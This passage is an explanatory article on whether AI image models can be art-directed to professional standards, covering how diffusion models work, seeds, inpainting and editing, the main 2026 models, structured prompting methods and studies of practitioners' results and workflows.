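# Can AI image models be art-directed to professional standards? Control, lighting, real-world scenes and fine detail

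## What art direction requires, and how image models work

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The leading models can also edit an existing picture according to an instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models.

Art direction means deciding how a picture should look and having somebody revise it until it matches that decision. Art directors do this in advertising, publishing and film, usually with photographers, illustrators and retouchers. To do it with an image model, they would need to be able to specify a picture, get one part changed without losing the rest, and receive a file that a client will pay for and publish. People who use these models disagree about whether this is possible. Some think current models can do it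 when the user has the right controls, some use them only for drafts, and others say that typing requests isn't direction at all.

### A brief and one round of revisions

In an ordinary job, a watch company might want a picture for a full magazine page and for its website. A steel watch with a black strap lies on a café table. Daylight comes through a window on the left. A mirror hangs on the wall behind the table, and beside it, slightly out of focus, two people shake hands. The top third of the picture stays plain to leave room for a headline.

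The photographer builds the set, shoots forty frames and sends six. The art director picks one and returns it with notes. The strap should be brown. A hanging lamp reaches into the headline space and has to go. The watch should turn a little towards the camera so people can read the dial. The handshake is right and should stay as it is.

The photographer still has the set standing, reshoots the watch at the new angle under the same light, and adds it to the chosen frame. A retoucher removes the lamp. The strap is harder than it looks because it appears on the table and in the mirror, and the retoucher has to recolour it in both places. A competent retoucher knows without being told that "Change the strap and nothing else" includes whatever the strap affects. The art director approves the second version, and a week later the client orders three more pictures for the same campaign, with the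 same watch and café but different people.

The professional standard, meaning the requirements a picture must meet before a client pays for it and publishes it, follows from this job:

1. Specified composition. Objects sit where the brief puts them, and the headline space stays empty.
2. Local change. The strap turns brown on request, wherever a viewer can see it.
3. Preservation. The handshake, the table and everything else that nobody asked to change stay as they were.
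4. Repeatability across a set. All four campaign pictures show one watch, and not four similar watches.
5. Believable light. With the window on the left, the shadows fall to the right, and they do so for the cup as well as for the watch.
6. Correct objects and actions. The watch has the right number of hands, the handshake joins two hands that belong to two people, and the mirror shows what a mirror in that place would show.
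7. A usable file. A US letter page at 300 pixels per inch, a common resolution for print, needs 2,550 by 3,300 pixels, or about 8.4 million. The lettering on the dial has to survive at that size.

A very attractive picture can still fail most of these. Somebody making pictures for fun can pick the prettiest of four results, but an art director has already decided what the picture should be and needs the result to get close to that. Clients don't expect a photographer or an image model to get everything right in the first round, but they do expect each round to end closer to the brief than the last. A model that gets nine things right in the first round but loses one with every correction may never meet the brief.

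The standard also assumes that a person makes the decisions, and people in the trade seem to want it that way. In a survey of more than 16,000 creators for a report by Adobe (2026), the maker of Photoshop, 75% described creative AI as integrated or essential to how they work, and 85% wanted to keep the final creative decision. Adobe sells these tools, and the 85% figure measures what creators want rather than whether the tools can follow their directions.

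### From noise to picture

The best-documented way of making pictures starts with compression, because working on every pixel directly would be slow. One network, the encoder, turns a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a matching decoder turns such a grid back into pixels. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers (three per pixel), and its compressed form holds 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. Each cell of the small grid stands for a patch of eight by eight pixels. The second hand of a small watch is thinner than that, so the decoder has to reconstruct its exact edge from very little information. Newer models keep more numbers per cell and lose less detail.

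A second network, usually what people mean by "the model", learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes a compressed picture *x*, draws a grid *n* of random numbers of the same size, and mixes the two in a proportion *t*:

*mixture* = (1 − *t*) · *x* + *t* · *n*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the picture's caption, and must predict *n* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. The software measures the error, adjusts the network slightly, and repeats this over an enormous number of captioned pictures. Researchers call this variant flow matching. The *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, written by a user on Hugging Face, lists FLUX 3, a current model, as a flow-matching diffusion transformer. A transformer is a network in which every part of the input can influence every other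 part.

To make a new picture, the software works in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, it gets a direction from the network and moves the whole grid slightly in the opposite direction, until no noise remains. The decoder then produces the pixels. Users can sometimes set the number of steps. Cloudflare's documentation page *flux 2 flex*, which covers a model from the previous FLUX generation, includes a "fast draft" that uses ten steps. While the grid is still mostly noise, the network's best prediction is a kind of average over all the pictures that could still come out. Early steps therefore determine where the large shapes go, and late steps determine texture and edges.

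This process never builds an explicit scene. The software keeps no list of objects, gives no lamp a position in space, and traces no ray of light to the mirror and back. Anything the network has learned about light and space came from examples. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX models, trains FLUX 3 jointly on images, video and audio in the hope that richer examples will help. Its *FLUX 3* (2026) argues that the different kinds of data constrain one another, since a sound has to match its impact and a motion has to fit the mass that moves. That is a reasonable hypothesis about physical consistency, but the argument alone doesn't establish that still pictures come out more consistent.

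The prompt steers all this because a text encoder turns the words into numbers that the network takes in at every step. Many systems strengthen the effect by computing two directions, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerating the difference:

*direction used* = *without* + *w* · (*with* − *without*)

A weight *w* above 1 makes pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less. Very high weights tend to give harsh, oversaturated pictures.

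Words are still a loose way to specify a layout. "A mirror behind it" leaves open how large the mirror is and where its frame cuts the wall, so the makers have added other inputs. A reference image is a picture supplied with the prompt to fix a subject, style, layout or colour. In the FLUX line, the software compresses the reference and feeds it into the transformer alongside the noisy grid, so that every patch of the new picture can draw on it. Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Image accepts up to ten references per request, along with boxes that mark where each element goes and hex codes, the six-digit codes that specify an exact screen colour. OpenAI's Images 2.5 has a feature called Sketch, which lets the user draw a rough layout by hand. The model redraws the watch from the reference rather than pasting it in, so small engraving can change.

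It is uncertain how far this account applies to the closed models. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, describes the architecture only as based on Gemini 3 Flash, Google's general model for text and images, and gives the picture output in tokens, the units in which language models read and write. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* outlines the training data and describes the safety filters at length, but does not describe the network that makes the picture. Both products may well remove noise in some form, but neither document confirms it.

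Some systems now add a planning stage before generating a picture or a checking stage afterwards. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a "Thinking" mode with Images 2.0 that can search the web and plan a layout before generating a picture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). On 8 October 2026, Midjourney began testing software that checks a finished picture for errors in objects, layout, anatomy or lettering and then generates again, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes*. This is a little like a revision round, but the software compares the picture with the prompt, which may not include everything the art director had in mind.

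### Why the same prompt gives different pictures

An image model given the café brief twice produces two different cafés. The prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified (the colour of the wall, the age of the people, the grain of the table), and the random starting noise determines the rest.

Several services let the user fix that noise with a seed, a whole number from which the software computes its random numbers. Cloudflare documents the seed in FLUX.2 as a way to make generation reproducible. In *AI Image Generation*, a detailed user's guide, Crosley reports that images made with the same seed in Midjourney version 8 are only 99% identical. The difference might matter on a watch dial, though it is harmless in a mood picture.

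An exact seed reproduces a picture only if the prompt stays the same. If the art director keeps the seed but changes "black strap" to "brown strap", the network computes a slightly different direction for every cell of the grid at every step, because in a transformer each word can influence each patch. Small differences in the early steps, when the layout is still forming, can move the lamp or replace a face. A seed also can't keep the watch the same in the three other campaign pictures, which place it in new scenes.

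A less obvious cause of variation is that some services expand a short prompt into a longer one before the model receives it. FLUX.2 has a setting to turn this on or off. Providers can also withdraw a version. Midjourney removed version 8.0 from use on 24 July 2026, as Crosley notes, so nobody can rerun a picture from that version even with the same prompt and seed. A studio that needs the same behaviour next year is safer with an open-weights model, whose files anyone can download and keep. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced such a model on 15 October 2026. It has 5.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers of a network, and comes with a base version that a studio can train further on its own products.

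### Generating, editing and inpainting

A user can ask for the brown strap in three ways, and they differ in what happens to the rest of the café.

Text-to-image generation starts from noise and a text prompt each time. If the user rewrites the prompt to change a strap in a café scene, the café changes too. This makes the method fast for finding a picture but poor for revising one.

With instruction editing, the user supplies the approved picture and writes "make the strap brown". In the FLUX design, the model then generates an entirely new picture, using the old one as a reference. It has learned to keep other details, such as the handshake, but how well it does so can vary. OpenAI's description of Images 2.5 as "better at editing only what you've asked for" is consistent with this, though the announcement gives no failure rate. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), based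 on a reporter's early trial, says the model keeps people and pets looking like themselves much better than its predecessor did and allows more detailed edits. The reporter judged the results by eye, though, and small errors are easier to miss in a pet's face than in a product its maker knows in detail.

Inpainting adds a mask, which marks the area the model may change. The software regenerates that area to fit its surroundings and can copy the original pixels back everywhere else, so preserving the rest of the picture no longer depends on what the network has learned. Midjourney's recent changes show the difference. The company opened its first version 8.2 edit model to users on 27 August 2026, and its *Edit Model for V8* listed instruction editing, inpainting and outpainting (extending a picture beyond its frame). According to the release notes on Releasebot, Midjourney changed the model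 on 24 September so that targeted edits alter only the pixels the user has selected. It said people could now edit repeatedly without degrading the picture, which they presumably could not do before.

The mask brings back the retoucher's problem. If the art director marks only the strap on the table, the strap turns brown but its reflection in the mirror stays black, so somebody has to notice the reflection and mark it too. Instruction editing redraws the whole picture, so in principle it could change the reflection without being told to, but it could also alter the handshake.

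Most makers now sell some mixture. Ideogram, whose current model is version 4.6, has a "Precise Edit" service that takes an instruction and an optional mask. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* presents a model in which the user lays out a picture with boxes and then edits it one box at a time, with the promise that everything untouched "stays exactly where it was". The company also has a separate tool, FLUX Erase, for removing a marked object along with its shadow and reflection. In ChatGPT, users can place a comment directly on the part of the picture they mean. OpenAI offers this as a way to focus an edit, which is a weaker promise than confining the edit to that part.

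### The main models in December 2026

New versions arrive every few months. Black Forest Labs released the latest, a successor to FLUX 3 Image, on 3 December (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

| Maker | Model | Released | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 8 September 2026 | GPT Image 1.5 (December 2025), Images 2.0 (April 2026) |
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 26 February 2026 | Nano Banana (August 2025), Nano Banana Pro (November 2025) |
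| Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3.1 Image | 3 December 2026 | FLUX.2 (November 2025), FLUX 3 Image (2026) |
| Ideogram | Ideogram 4.6 | 19 November 2026 | Ideogram 4.5 |
| Midjourney | Version 8.2 | summer 2026 | Version 8.1 (April 2026) |
| Adobe | Firefly Image Model 5 | 28 October 2025 | earlier Firefly models |

A test from the spring of 2026 cannot have covered Images 2.5, any FLUX 3 model or Ideogram 4.6, because they were released later.

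The model names can also be confusing. OpenAI sells Images 2.5 to developers as two models: GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, the faster default, and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, which takes longer and which OpenAI recommends for campaign work and polished product pictures. Earlier models in the line include gpt-image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, and before that GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI introduced GPT Image 1.5 in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), with a similar promise of precise edits that keep details intact.

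"Nano Banana" began as a codename for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, and Google kept using the name. Nano Banana 2 is formally called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Writing for Google in *Nano Banana 2*, Raisinghani (2026) said it combined the quality of the Pro model with the speed of the smaller one. A cheaper Nano Banana 2 Lite followed later in 2026, and by December there was a Nano Banana 2.1, which Black Forest Labs compared with its own new release.

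Midjourney describes a different priority from the rest. *Version 8.2*, the launch note for its current model, promises bolder and fresher pictures, fewer random failures, and a better grasp of each user's taste, learned from their ratings. That helps people looking for a picture they will like, but an art director with a fixed layout gets more from the edit model that came afterwards.

The models also differ in how many pixels they produce. By its maker's figures, FLUX 3.1 Image takes 3 seconds to produce 1 megapixel (a million pixels) and under 15 to produce 16 megapixels, well above the 8.4 megapixels the magazine page needs. Ideogram 4.6 goes up to 4K. Midjourney's version 8 models reach 2,048 pixels without a separate enlarging step, according to Crosley. The Letter Two's *Adobe Unveils Firefly 5 With Photorealistic Images and Layered Prompt-Based Editing* (2025) reports that Firefly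 Image Model 5 natively produces up to four megapixels. That covers about half the page at print resolution. Enough pixels are easier to get than correct detail, and a 16-megapixel picture can still have meaningless markings on the dial. Files from Images 2.5 also carry C2PA metadata (a standard label that names the tool) and an invisible watermark, so a client should expect that others can identify the picture as machine-made.

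Adobe belongs in the table only in part, because its main product is the software in which designers use the models. From October 2025, Photoshop users could run Generative Fill, the program's inpainting tool, on Firefly, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or FLUX.1 Kontext, an older FLUX editing model, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s End-Of-Year Updates Are All AI* (2025). By April 2026, Adobe (2026) offered more than 30 models in Firefly, its AI studio, along with an assistant that follows written instructions to carry out multi-step jobs across its programs. "Made in Photoshop" therefore no longer identifies a model. If a model recolours the strap but leaves the mirror unchanged, a designer can also fix the mirror by hand on a separate layer, using Photoshop's older tools. Whether the finished picture then counts as the model's success or the designer's depends on how much of the job the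 designer did by hand.

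## The view that image models can now be directed

People who hold this view blame most bad pictures on bad instructions. A photographer told only to shoot "a watch in a café" would also miss what the art director wanted. Image models now accept long briefs, product photographs and exact positions, so an art director who uses all of these should get close to the intended picture.

Adobe Design's *Creative direction* argues from a designer's perspective that image models can be directed. "The model doesn't know what a good image looks like. You do," it says, and it advises designers to describe pictures in the terms they already use, such as tone, style and composition. It concedes that first results are often coherent but lifeless, and says one or two more rounds can turn an unusable picture into the right one. This advice is meant for presentation decks, though, where a picture mostly has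 to feel right, while the watch company needs a picture of one particular watch.

The cartoonist Kramer is less friendly to AI images but offers some support for this view. In *Editorial illustration*, Kramer promises never to pass off generated pictures as handmade, but thinks models like Nano Banana can give "nearly anything you want visually". Kramer thinks AI illustrations fail because nobody worked out a good idea with an art director first. Kramer therefore agrees with this view about the problem, though not necessarily about the solution.

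The tools have also changed since 2023. It's Nice That's *Art direction vs artificial intelligence*, a feature from that year, describes a campaign that the agency Base Design made for the Brussels opera house La Monnaie with DALL-E, an early OpenAI model. The designers, who had little more than a text box to direct the model with, planned to let the client generate pictures too. Shortly before the launch, they found some of the new pictures weaker than the ones they had pitched, and they took back control with animation and ordinary design work.

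### Briefs with labels

A structured prompt splits the brief into labelled fields, so the writer notices what is missing. Cazzaniga (2026), in *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image*, sets out a detailed version for the model better known as Nano Banana Pro. It has seven core labels, and the café brief might fill them like this:

| Label | Café brief |
|---|---|
| Subject | Steel watch with a black strap, lying on a wooden table |
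| Style | Magazine advertisement, realistic photograph |
| Lighting | Daylight from a window on the left |
| Background | Plain wall with a mirror; two people shaking hands, slightly out of focus |
| Composition | Upright page, watch in the lower half |
| Mandatory | Top third empty; dial readable; one strap colour on the table and in the mirror |
| Prohibitions | No lettering except on the dial; no extra hands |

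The last two labels take three to ten items each. Cazzaniga wants every mandatory item to be something anybody can check, such as a colour code, and not a judgement like "beautiful". He breaks this rule in his own sample prompt for a living room, which lists "professional photography standards" as mandatory.

The method has three levels. At the lowest, the user writes a free-form sentence in under a minute to find out what the model assumes by default. The middle level, meant for drafts, uses the seven labels and takes about five minutes. At the top level, the user spends more than fifteen minutes, adds as many as five more labels, and replaces adjectives with numbers such as lens lengths and color temperatures. Cazzaniga puts the user's control at about 5%, 85% and 95% for the three levels, but these are design targets that he didn't measure.

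A longer brief with more labels leaves fewer surprises, but it can't cover everything, because some decisions require seeing a picture. The art director in the café job banned the hanging lamp after seeing it in the chosen frame, and nobody would think to exclude one in the brief before it had appeared.

Designers can have a language model draft these prompts. The Adobe Design author does this and then corrects the draft. The author also gives the model one to three reference images and asks for a style description in JSON, a text format made of labelled fields. Designers can reuse that description in prompts for other subjects or other image models. Teams can also share wording. In a case study on a Moncler brand film, Think with Google describes a team that locked its descriptions of clothing, characters, locations and lighting in a common tool, so that everyone generated stills from the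 same text. The team still retouched the images and placed the logo afterwards.

### Boxes and reference images

Users can position objects in FLUX 3 Image by typing box coordinates into the prompt. According to Runware, which sells access to image models, each object gets a name and a box in a JSON table, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. On the café page of 2,550 by 3,300 pixels, one unit is about 2.6 pixels wide and 3.3 pixels high. That is fine enough for almost any layout, although the model may not fill a box exactly.

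A box sets the watch's position and size, but not which way the dial faces. Boxes mark where objects go, so they can't reserve the empty space the headline needs. The user can keep every box out of the top third and ask for plain wall there, but this again relies on a written instruction.

*BBQ-to-Image* (2026) puts box coordinates and colour values directly into the caption. In one example, the user swaps a man and a woman, or moves a dog to the right, by changing only the numbers and generating again. The researchers credit this to separate control over layout and colour. If the method is as reliable as the example suggests, a designer could follow a layout note such as "watch two centimetres lower" by changing a few coordinates.

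Reference images can specify details that words and boxes can't, such as the exact shape of a product. With a model like the one in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), the user can supply a picture of a watch and write "on a café table". A JSON style profile would preserve the mood of that picture but not the watch itself. Gemini 3 Pro Image accepts up to fourteen reference images, but Cazzaniga got the most coherent pictures with one to three. He also found that advertising campaigns with reference images met their briefs better than campaigns that described the brand only in text.

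Layout control is older than these models. From 2023, Stable Diffusion users could add ControlNet, an extra network that steered the picture towards a supplied sketch, posed stick figure or depth map (a picture in which brightness stands for distance). Each kind of guide usually needed its own trained add-on. Newer products have much of this control built in, since users can supply a drawing as another input picture and a layout as text. Black Forest Labs included layout boxes in both its full model and its small open one, FLUX 3 Image Klein.

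Researchers are still developing ControlNets, however. *Proportion and Perspective Control for Flow-Based Image Generation* (Boudier and Caselles-Dupré, 2025) introduces two for a newer type of model. One takes boxes, and the other takes vanishing lines, the receding lines that set the perspective of a scene. An art director who needs a table to recede at a certain angle may still want this older kind of tool, because a flat box can't specify the angle.

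### One practitioner's 621 prompts

Cazzaniga tested his method on his own work. He counts 621 prompts and about 4,800 images between September 2025 and February 2026. Only 850 of the images appear in the logs of Replicate, a service that runs models for paying users. About 300 more are infographics he published, and he estimated the rest from chat sessions and a multiplier for small corrections. The logs are evidence that he generated pictures, but not that the pictures met the brief. The September start is also a little odd, because Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro Image until November 2025.

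For each prompt he looked at the result and marked every mandatory item and every prohibition as respected or violated:

| Kind of work | Prompts | Mandatory items respected | Prohibitions respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 62 | 91% | 95% |
| Products | 217 | 91% | 95% |
| Editorial | 149 | 92% | 95% |
| Storyboards | 41 | 89% | 91% |
| Campaigns | 77 | 90% | 92% |
| Infographics | 75 | over 95% | over 95% |

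Across the first five kinds, the averages are 91% and 94%. These are good numbers, but a client needs a picture in which every item is right. Suppose a prompt has five mandatory items and five prohibitions, and each fails independently at the average rate. The chance that all ten come out right is

0.91⁵ × 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.46

so a little under half of the pictures would pass. Errors probably cluster in the worse pictures, which would raise that share. Even so, the figures are compatible with an art director rejecting a large part of what comes back.

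The percentages may also be too high. Cazzaniga notes that his records leave out corrections he didn't write down. A missing correction makes a failed picture look like a success, so the omissions inflate the percentages, although he calls the bias conservative. He also points out that a forbidden flaw is easy to notice while a mandatory item needs careful checking. If so, he is more likely to have missed failures among the mandatory items.

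Outsiders can check only the infographics, because those appeared in 75 public posts. Cazzaniga reports that more than 95% were right at the first attempt. Most of the others had misplaced text, and a few had a wrong letter or two. He didn't keep an exact count of the failures and recalled the proportions later.

He also compared labelled briefs with unlabelled ones, which matters more for the argument than the compliance rates because a good model might follow any detailed brief. He wrote the same information once as ordinary prose and once under labels, generated ten images from each, and had two raters count how many in each batch were substantially alike. The prose versions gave 3 to 6 similar images out of ten, and the labelled versions 7 to 9. If the result holds up, it is useful for a series like the watch campaign. However, the raters counted only agreement within a batch, so ten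 images with the same mistake would get the top score. They also ignored small differences in detail, which can make one watch look like four similar watches across a campaign.

Forty people tried the method in a workshop and said they could produce work fit for clients. Cazzaniga gathered their feedback informally, without a questionnaire. Nobody has yet repeated the compliance count on another person's jobs.

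He acknowledges the method's limits. Storyboards did worst because one prompt can't keep many frames consistent. He sent about 19 jobs to other tools. His rules assign local repairs to programs with masks, and work that needs exact geometry to Midjourney combined with manual compositing. He suspects that the model distinguishes only warm, neutral and cool light, so 3,200 and 3,500 kelvin would look the same. The picture also got worse each time he fed a result back in for another edit, and he considers the third such edit unfit for delivery without repair.

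His answer to that last problem is to rewrite the prompt and start again from the original material instead of revising the picture. That makes sense for Gemini 3 Pro Image, but it is a strange kind of art direction. In the café job, the art director wanted to keep the approved handshake, and a new generation puts it at risk again. The method is evidence that users can do a good job of specifying a picture in advance. Their ability to correct it afterward depends on the editing tools, including the newer ones that change a finished image box by box.

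### A picture book in 320 hours

In *Beyond Generation*, Kawa (2026) counted the hours it took to complete a whole job to publication quality. Kawa, an illustrator and academic in Japan, compared two picture books with 15 illustrations each: *Carpe Diem*, drawn by hand in 2020, and *Golden Drops Opening the Sky*, made in 2026 with Midjourney version 6, which is now well out of date.

The work began with the concept and story, then moved through storyboards, sketches, illustrations and finishing to page layout. For the new book, Kawa built software that offered themes, compositions and colours as menu choices and used about 200 of Kawa's earlier artworks as style references. The software queued many variants of a prompt in the background, so Kawa could compare results without waiting for each one.

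| Stage | 2020, by hand | 2026, with Midjourney v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the story | 41.2 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Main illustration | 1,203.6 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Completion by hand | 603.3 hours | 235.3 hours |
| Everything else | 314.7 hours | 76.1 hours |
| Total | 2,162.8 hours | 320.4 hours |

That is a saving of 85%. The hours come from Kawa's own task logs and include only direct work, not breaks or time spent thinking away from the task. They also leave out the time spent building the software, but that would have had to exceed 1,800 hours to cancel the saving on this one book, and Kawa can use the software again. The baseline is a bigger problem, because it is a different book from six years earlier, whose author has gained experience since. The exact figure therefore means little, but a large saving is hard to doubt when the main illustrations took over a thousand hours for the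 earlier book and about one hour for this one.

Completion, meaning retouching and correction by hand, took 73% of the remaining time, or nearly 16 hours per illustration. Across the book, Kawa spent only 12 hours of this work removing small faults and evening out textures, compared with 72 hours matching the style from page to page and 61 repairing continuity between scenes. Faces and expressions took another 44 hours, lighting and atmosphere 28, and backgrounds and props 18. Individual pictures were often plausible, but brush texture, edge softness and colour varied across the book, and objects or light directions didn't always fit the story.

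More than half of the handwork therefore went into making fifteen pictures belong together, the same repeatability that the watch company wants across its four pictures. Supporters of the view can answer that Kawa had expected completion to take 500 hours but needed fewer than 250, using a model that lacks the controls of current ones. Kawa expects handwork to remain important as models improve, because somebody has to decide what the story needs. No outside judges assessed the finished book, so the only evidence of its quality is Kawa's opinion and the pictures themselves.

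### Two commissions

A two-page advertisement for the fashion company Guess in the August 2025 print edition of *Vogue* featured AI-generated models. The London studio Seraphinne Vallora made it, and the process it describes sounds much like an ordinary commission. Futurism reports that one of the founders told the BBC they showed the client ten draft models, and the client chose a blonde and a brunette to develop further. According to Allison's *Her features are flawless*, the studio says such work can take several weeks and hundreds of iterations to get the product's texture, movement and details right. The founders also told Marketing-Interactive that they use mood boards, stylists and, occasionally, real photographers and models to test poses.

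These are the studio's own descriptions. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Models Now Appear in 'Vogue' Magazine* (2025) notes that the company didn't answer commenters who asked for proof that it had used a photographer, and that its website advertises savings on photographers and sets. Aperture's *Fashion Photography's AI Reckoning* found that the model's face changed subtly from picture to picture and that her skin looked like plastic. Guess still paid for the pictures and *Vogue* printed them, so they were commercially acceptable even though, at least to one critic, they failed on repeatability. Allison doesn't name the image model behind them, so the advertisement isn't evidence for or against any particular version.

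In April 2026, *The New Yorker* ran a portrait, possibly animated, of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by the artist David Szauder, credited as "Generated using A.I." The magazine had commissioned AI-animated work from Szauder before, according to AI Chief's *Why AI Articles Don’t Need AI Art*, a repost of an article from The Verge. AI Directory's *The New Yorker Used AI Generated Art for a Sam Altman Profile*, which draws on the same article, describes Szauder as no newcomer. The magazine therefore relied on an experienced artist to use the model for its brief. Its decision to hire him again supports the claim that the tools fit into professional work, but is much weaker evidence of what an art director could do alone.

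### Who picks the examples

Critics object that most of the good examples come from people with something to sell. In its announcement of FLUX 3.1 Image, Black Forest Labs shows an impressive edit in which exactly one seat in a hall of pale blue seats turns yellow, but readers can't tell how many attempts it took or which other edits the company left out. The company used its own evaluations to rank FLUX 3 Image Klein first, and the only closed models in the comparison were Ideogram 4.5 and its own older FLUX.2 [pro]. For FLUX 3.1 it cites an outside ranking, which is better. However, that ranking uses Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, and an image can win a comparison even if an object such as a watch is in the wrong place.

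Enthusiasts' tests have similar problems. Serebrennikova's *13 Best AI Image Generators of 2026*, a ranking by a film school that promotes its AI course on the same page, gives GPT Image 2 a score of 9.89 out of 10 for following prompts, but says the model goes wrong when a prompt isn't precise enough and then needs "numerous reruns". Midjourney 8.1 scores 9.72 in the same category, yet a few lines later the article lists prompt adherence among its weaknesses, so it's hard to know what the scores measure.

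Supporters of this view reply that professionals have always shown only their best work. The photographer in the café job shot forty frames and sent six, and nobody considered the other thirty-four a failure of photography. If a studio generates three hundred pictures and delivers two good ones on time and within budget, the client has no reason to care about the rest. This is a fair argument when the task is to find a picture, but it is weaker for revisions, where the art director has already chosen one and wants to change only the strap.

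Supporters can also point out that their best evidence includes the methods' failures. Kawa logged the 235 hours of handwork, and Cazzaniga lists the jobs he sends elsewhere. But both tested methods they had built and judged the results themselves. A more convincing test would give the same briefs and correction notes to people with no stake in the method, and count every attempt until an independent art director approved the picture.

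## The view that image models are for drafts

People who hold this view are often impressed by image models. They find that a model produces a nearly finished picture in minutes, but the remaining corrections take so long that a professional does better to discard it and finish the job another way. For the café advertisement, an art director might generate a few pictures to agree on the mood with the client, but still book the photographer.

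Whether this makes sense depends on how long the corrections take compared with making the picture by other means. Kawa's generated picture book needed long corrections by hand but still took far less time than the hand-drawn one. That fits a mild version of the view, in which a model makes a rough picture and a person finishes it. In the stronger version, the generated picture isn't worth correcting. Kawa was free to decide what was good enough, but a watch company's advertisement has to show a watch the company makes.

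### AI use from first idea to finished work

*AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) surveyed 443 designers between August 2025 and February 2026 about their most recent project. It divided design work into four stages: Discover (research), Define (stating the problem), Develop (making possible solutions) and Deliver (testing and finishing the chosen one).

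| Stage | Designers using any AI | Standalone image generators, share of AI tools named | AI features in design software, share of AI tools named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | 71.8% | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| Define | 65.5% | 2.9% | 25.1% |
| Develop | 52.1% | 51.5% | 20.6% |
| Deliver | 41.1% | 2.6% | 33.1% |

Part of the drop from 51.5% to 2.6%, which appears to strongly support the drafts view, may come from the design of the questionnaire. It listed Midjourney, DALL·E and Firefly as tick boxes only in the Develop stage, so anyone who used them to finish work had to type in the name. The Deliver stage had a tick box for Photoshop's Generative Fill, but the survey counts that as a feature of design software, even though an image model generates the fill. A designer who finished a picture with FLUX inside Photoshop would therefore appear in the last column.

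The decline in AI use of any kind is harder to explain away. However, only 40 of the respondents were graphic designers. Most of the others design products, apps or websites, so they usually don't deliver pictures. Also, 47% of the sample were in Iran.

*PromptMap* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) interviewed and observed six frequent users of image models, four of them professional artists. They typically started with a vague idea, for a film for example, and generated pictures until they found something useful. The paper distinguishes this exploration from production, where the user has a clear target before generating anything. Even when exploring, the artists often wanted to return to an earlier attempt and couldn't easily find it in the usual scrolling list of past prompts.

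*Understanding Creative Design Practices among Data Artists* (2026) reports something similar in a neighbouring field, where people who turn data into graphics used AI to build prototypes, explore data and get a second opinion. One kept her first AI prototype and refined it by hand in Figma, a design program. This is again the mild version of the view, since she thought the draft was worth finishing.

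### Eight people and their own tasks

The most direct evidence comes from *RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study by five researchers at Apple and an intern. They recruited eight people from their own organisation who make images at work: two graphic designers, an interface designer, a visual designer, an art director, an account manager, a machine-learning engineer and a marketing manager. The researchers asked each of them to bring a real task. The art director, for instance, brought a set of sales illustrations, and the interface designer brought stickers for a messaging app.

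Each session was a video call lasting about an hour. Participants worked on their task in an ordinary chat interface and in reComposer, the researchers' own tool, and talked through what they were doing. The researchers varied which interface came first, so that practice with the task wouldn't always favour the same one.

ReComposer plans a picture before generating it. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reads the request, asks the user about missing details, and lists what the image model would otherwise assume. For the café picture, it might ask how old the two people are and what they are wearing. It then lays out the plan as cards, such as subject, composition, background, lighting, palette and typography, leaving out any that don't suit the task. Users can drag objects on the composition card, pick colours on the palette card, and add their own reference images. They can also set how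 closely the model should follow each card, on a four-step scale from ignoring it to treating it as fixed. When they press "Generate", the software combines the cards into one long prompt with preview pictures attached. Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image generate the pictures.

In the interviews, none of the eight participants reported using an image model to make a final image before the study. Four had used one occasionally, early in a job, mostly to brainstorm styles or make mock-ups. They then discarded the results and did the rest by hand. The other four hadn't used image models, so the finding that nobody made final images with them is weaker evidence than it sounds.

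The visual designer said models get to 90% very quickly, but "dialing in that last 10% is so difficult". For these participants, the last 10% includes requirements that a client won't compromise on, however good the rest of the picture looks. One graphic designer had to use fonts and colours approved by the company. The interface designer had to match a company-owned character style. Several needed sets of pictures that belonged together, such as storyboard frames, icons or the figures in a slide deck.

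The chat interface made small corrections risky. The account manager found that a request to "zoom in" could change the whole layout. Several participants, including the account manager and the interface designer, had to start a new chat because the model had stopped making the changes they asked for. The researchers describe a similar Gemini chat about an infographic for a museum entrance, but don't give the model's version. When the user asked for a circular layout, the model kept the corridor from its first picture and added round decorations. When the user then asked for a grid, the model changed the layout, but it also changed the panels' contents, labels and colours.

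This helps explain why getting 90% of the way to a finished image is little indication that a model can do the rest. The next request may produce another picture that is wrong somewhere else.

Participants made an average of 11.4 edits with reComposer and 4.8 in the chat interface, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The extra edits don't show that participants got closer to a finished picture, because the researchers report no independent judgement of the pictures and no count of how many were used. An art director would normally want fewer rounds of corrections. Participants may have made more edits with reComposer because, as the visual designer said, the palette of options made it inviting to tweak something and see what happened. Each edit may also have achieved less, since a single chat message can ask for three changes that reComposer spreads over three cards. In the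 chat, some people may have stopped because they were satisfied, and others because they had given up.

### Anchoring on the first picture

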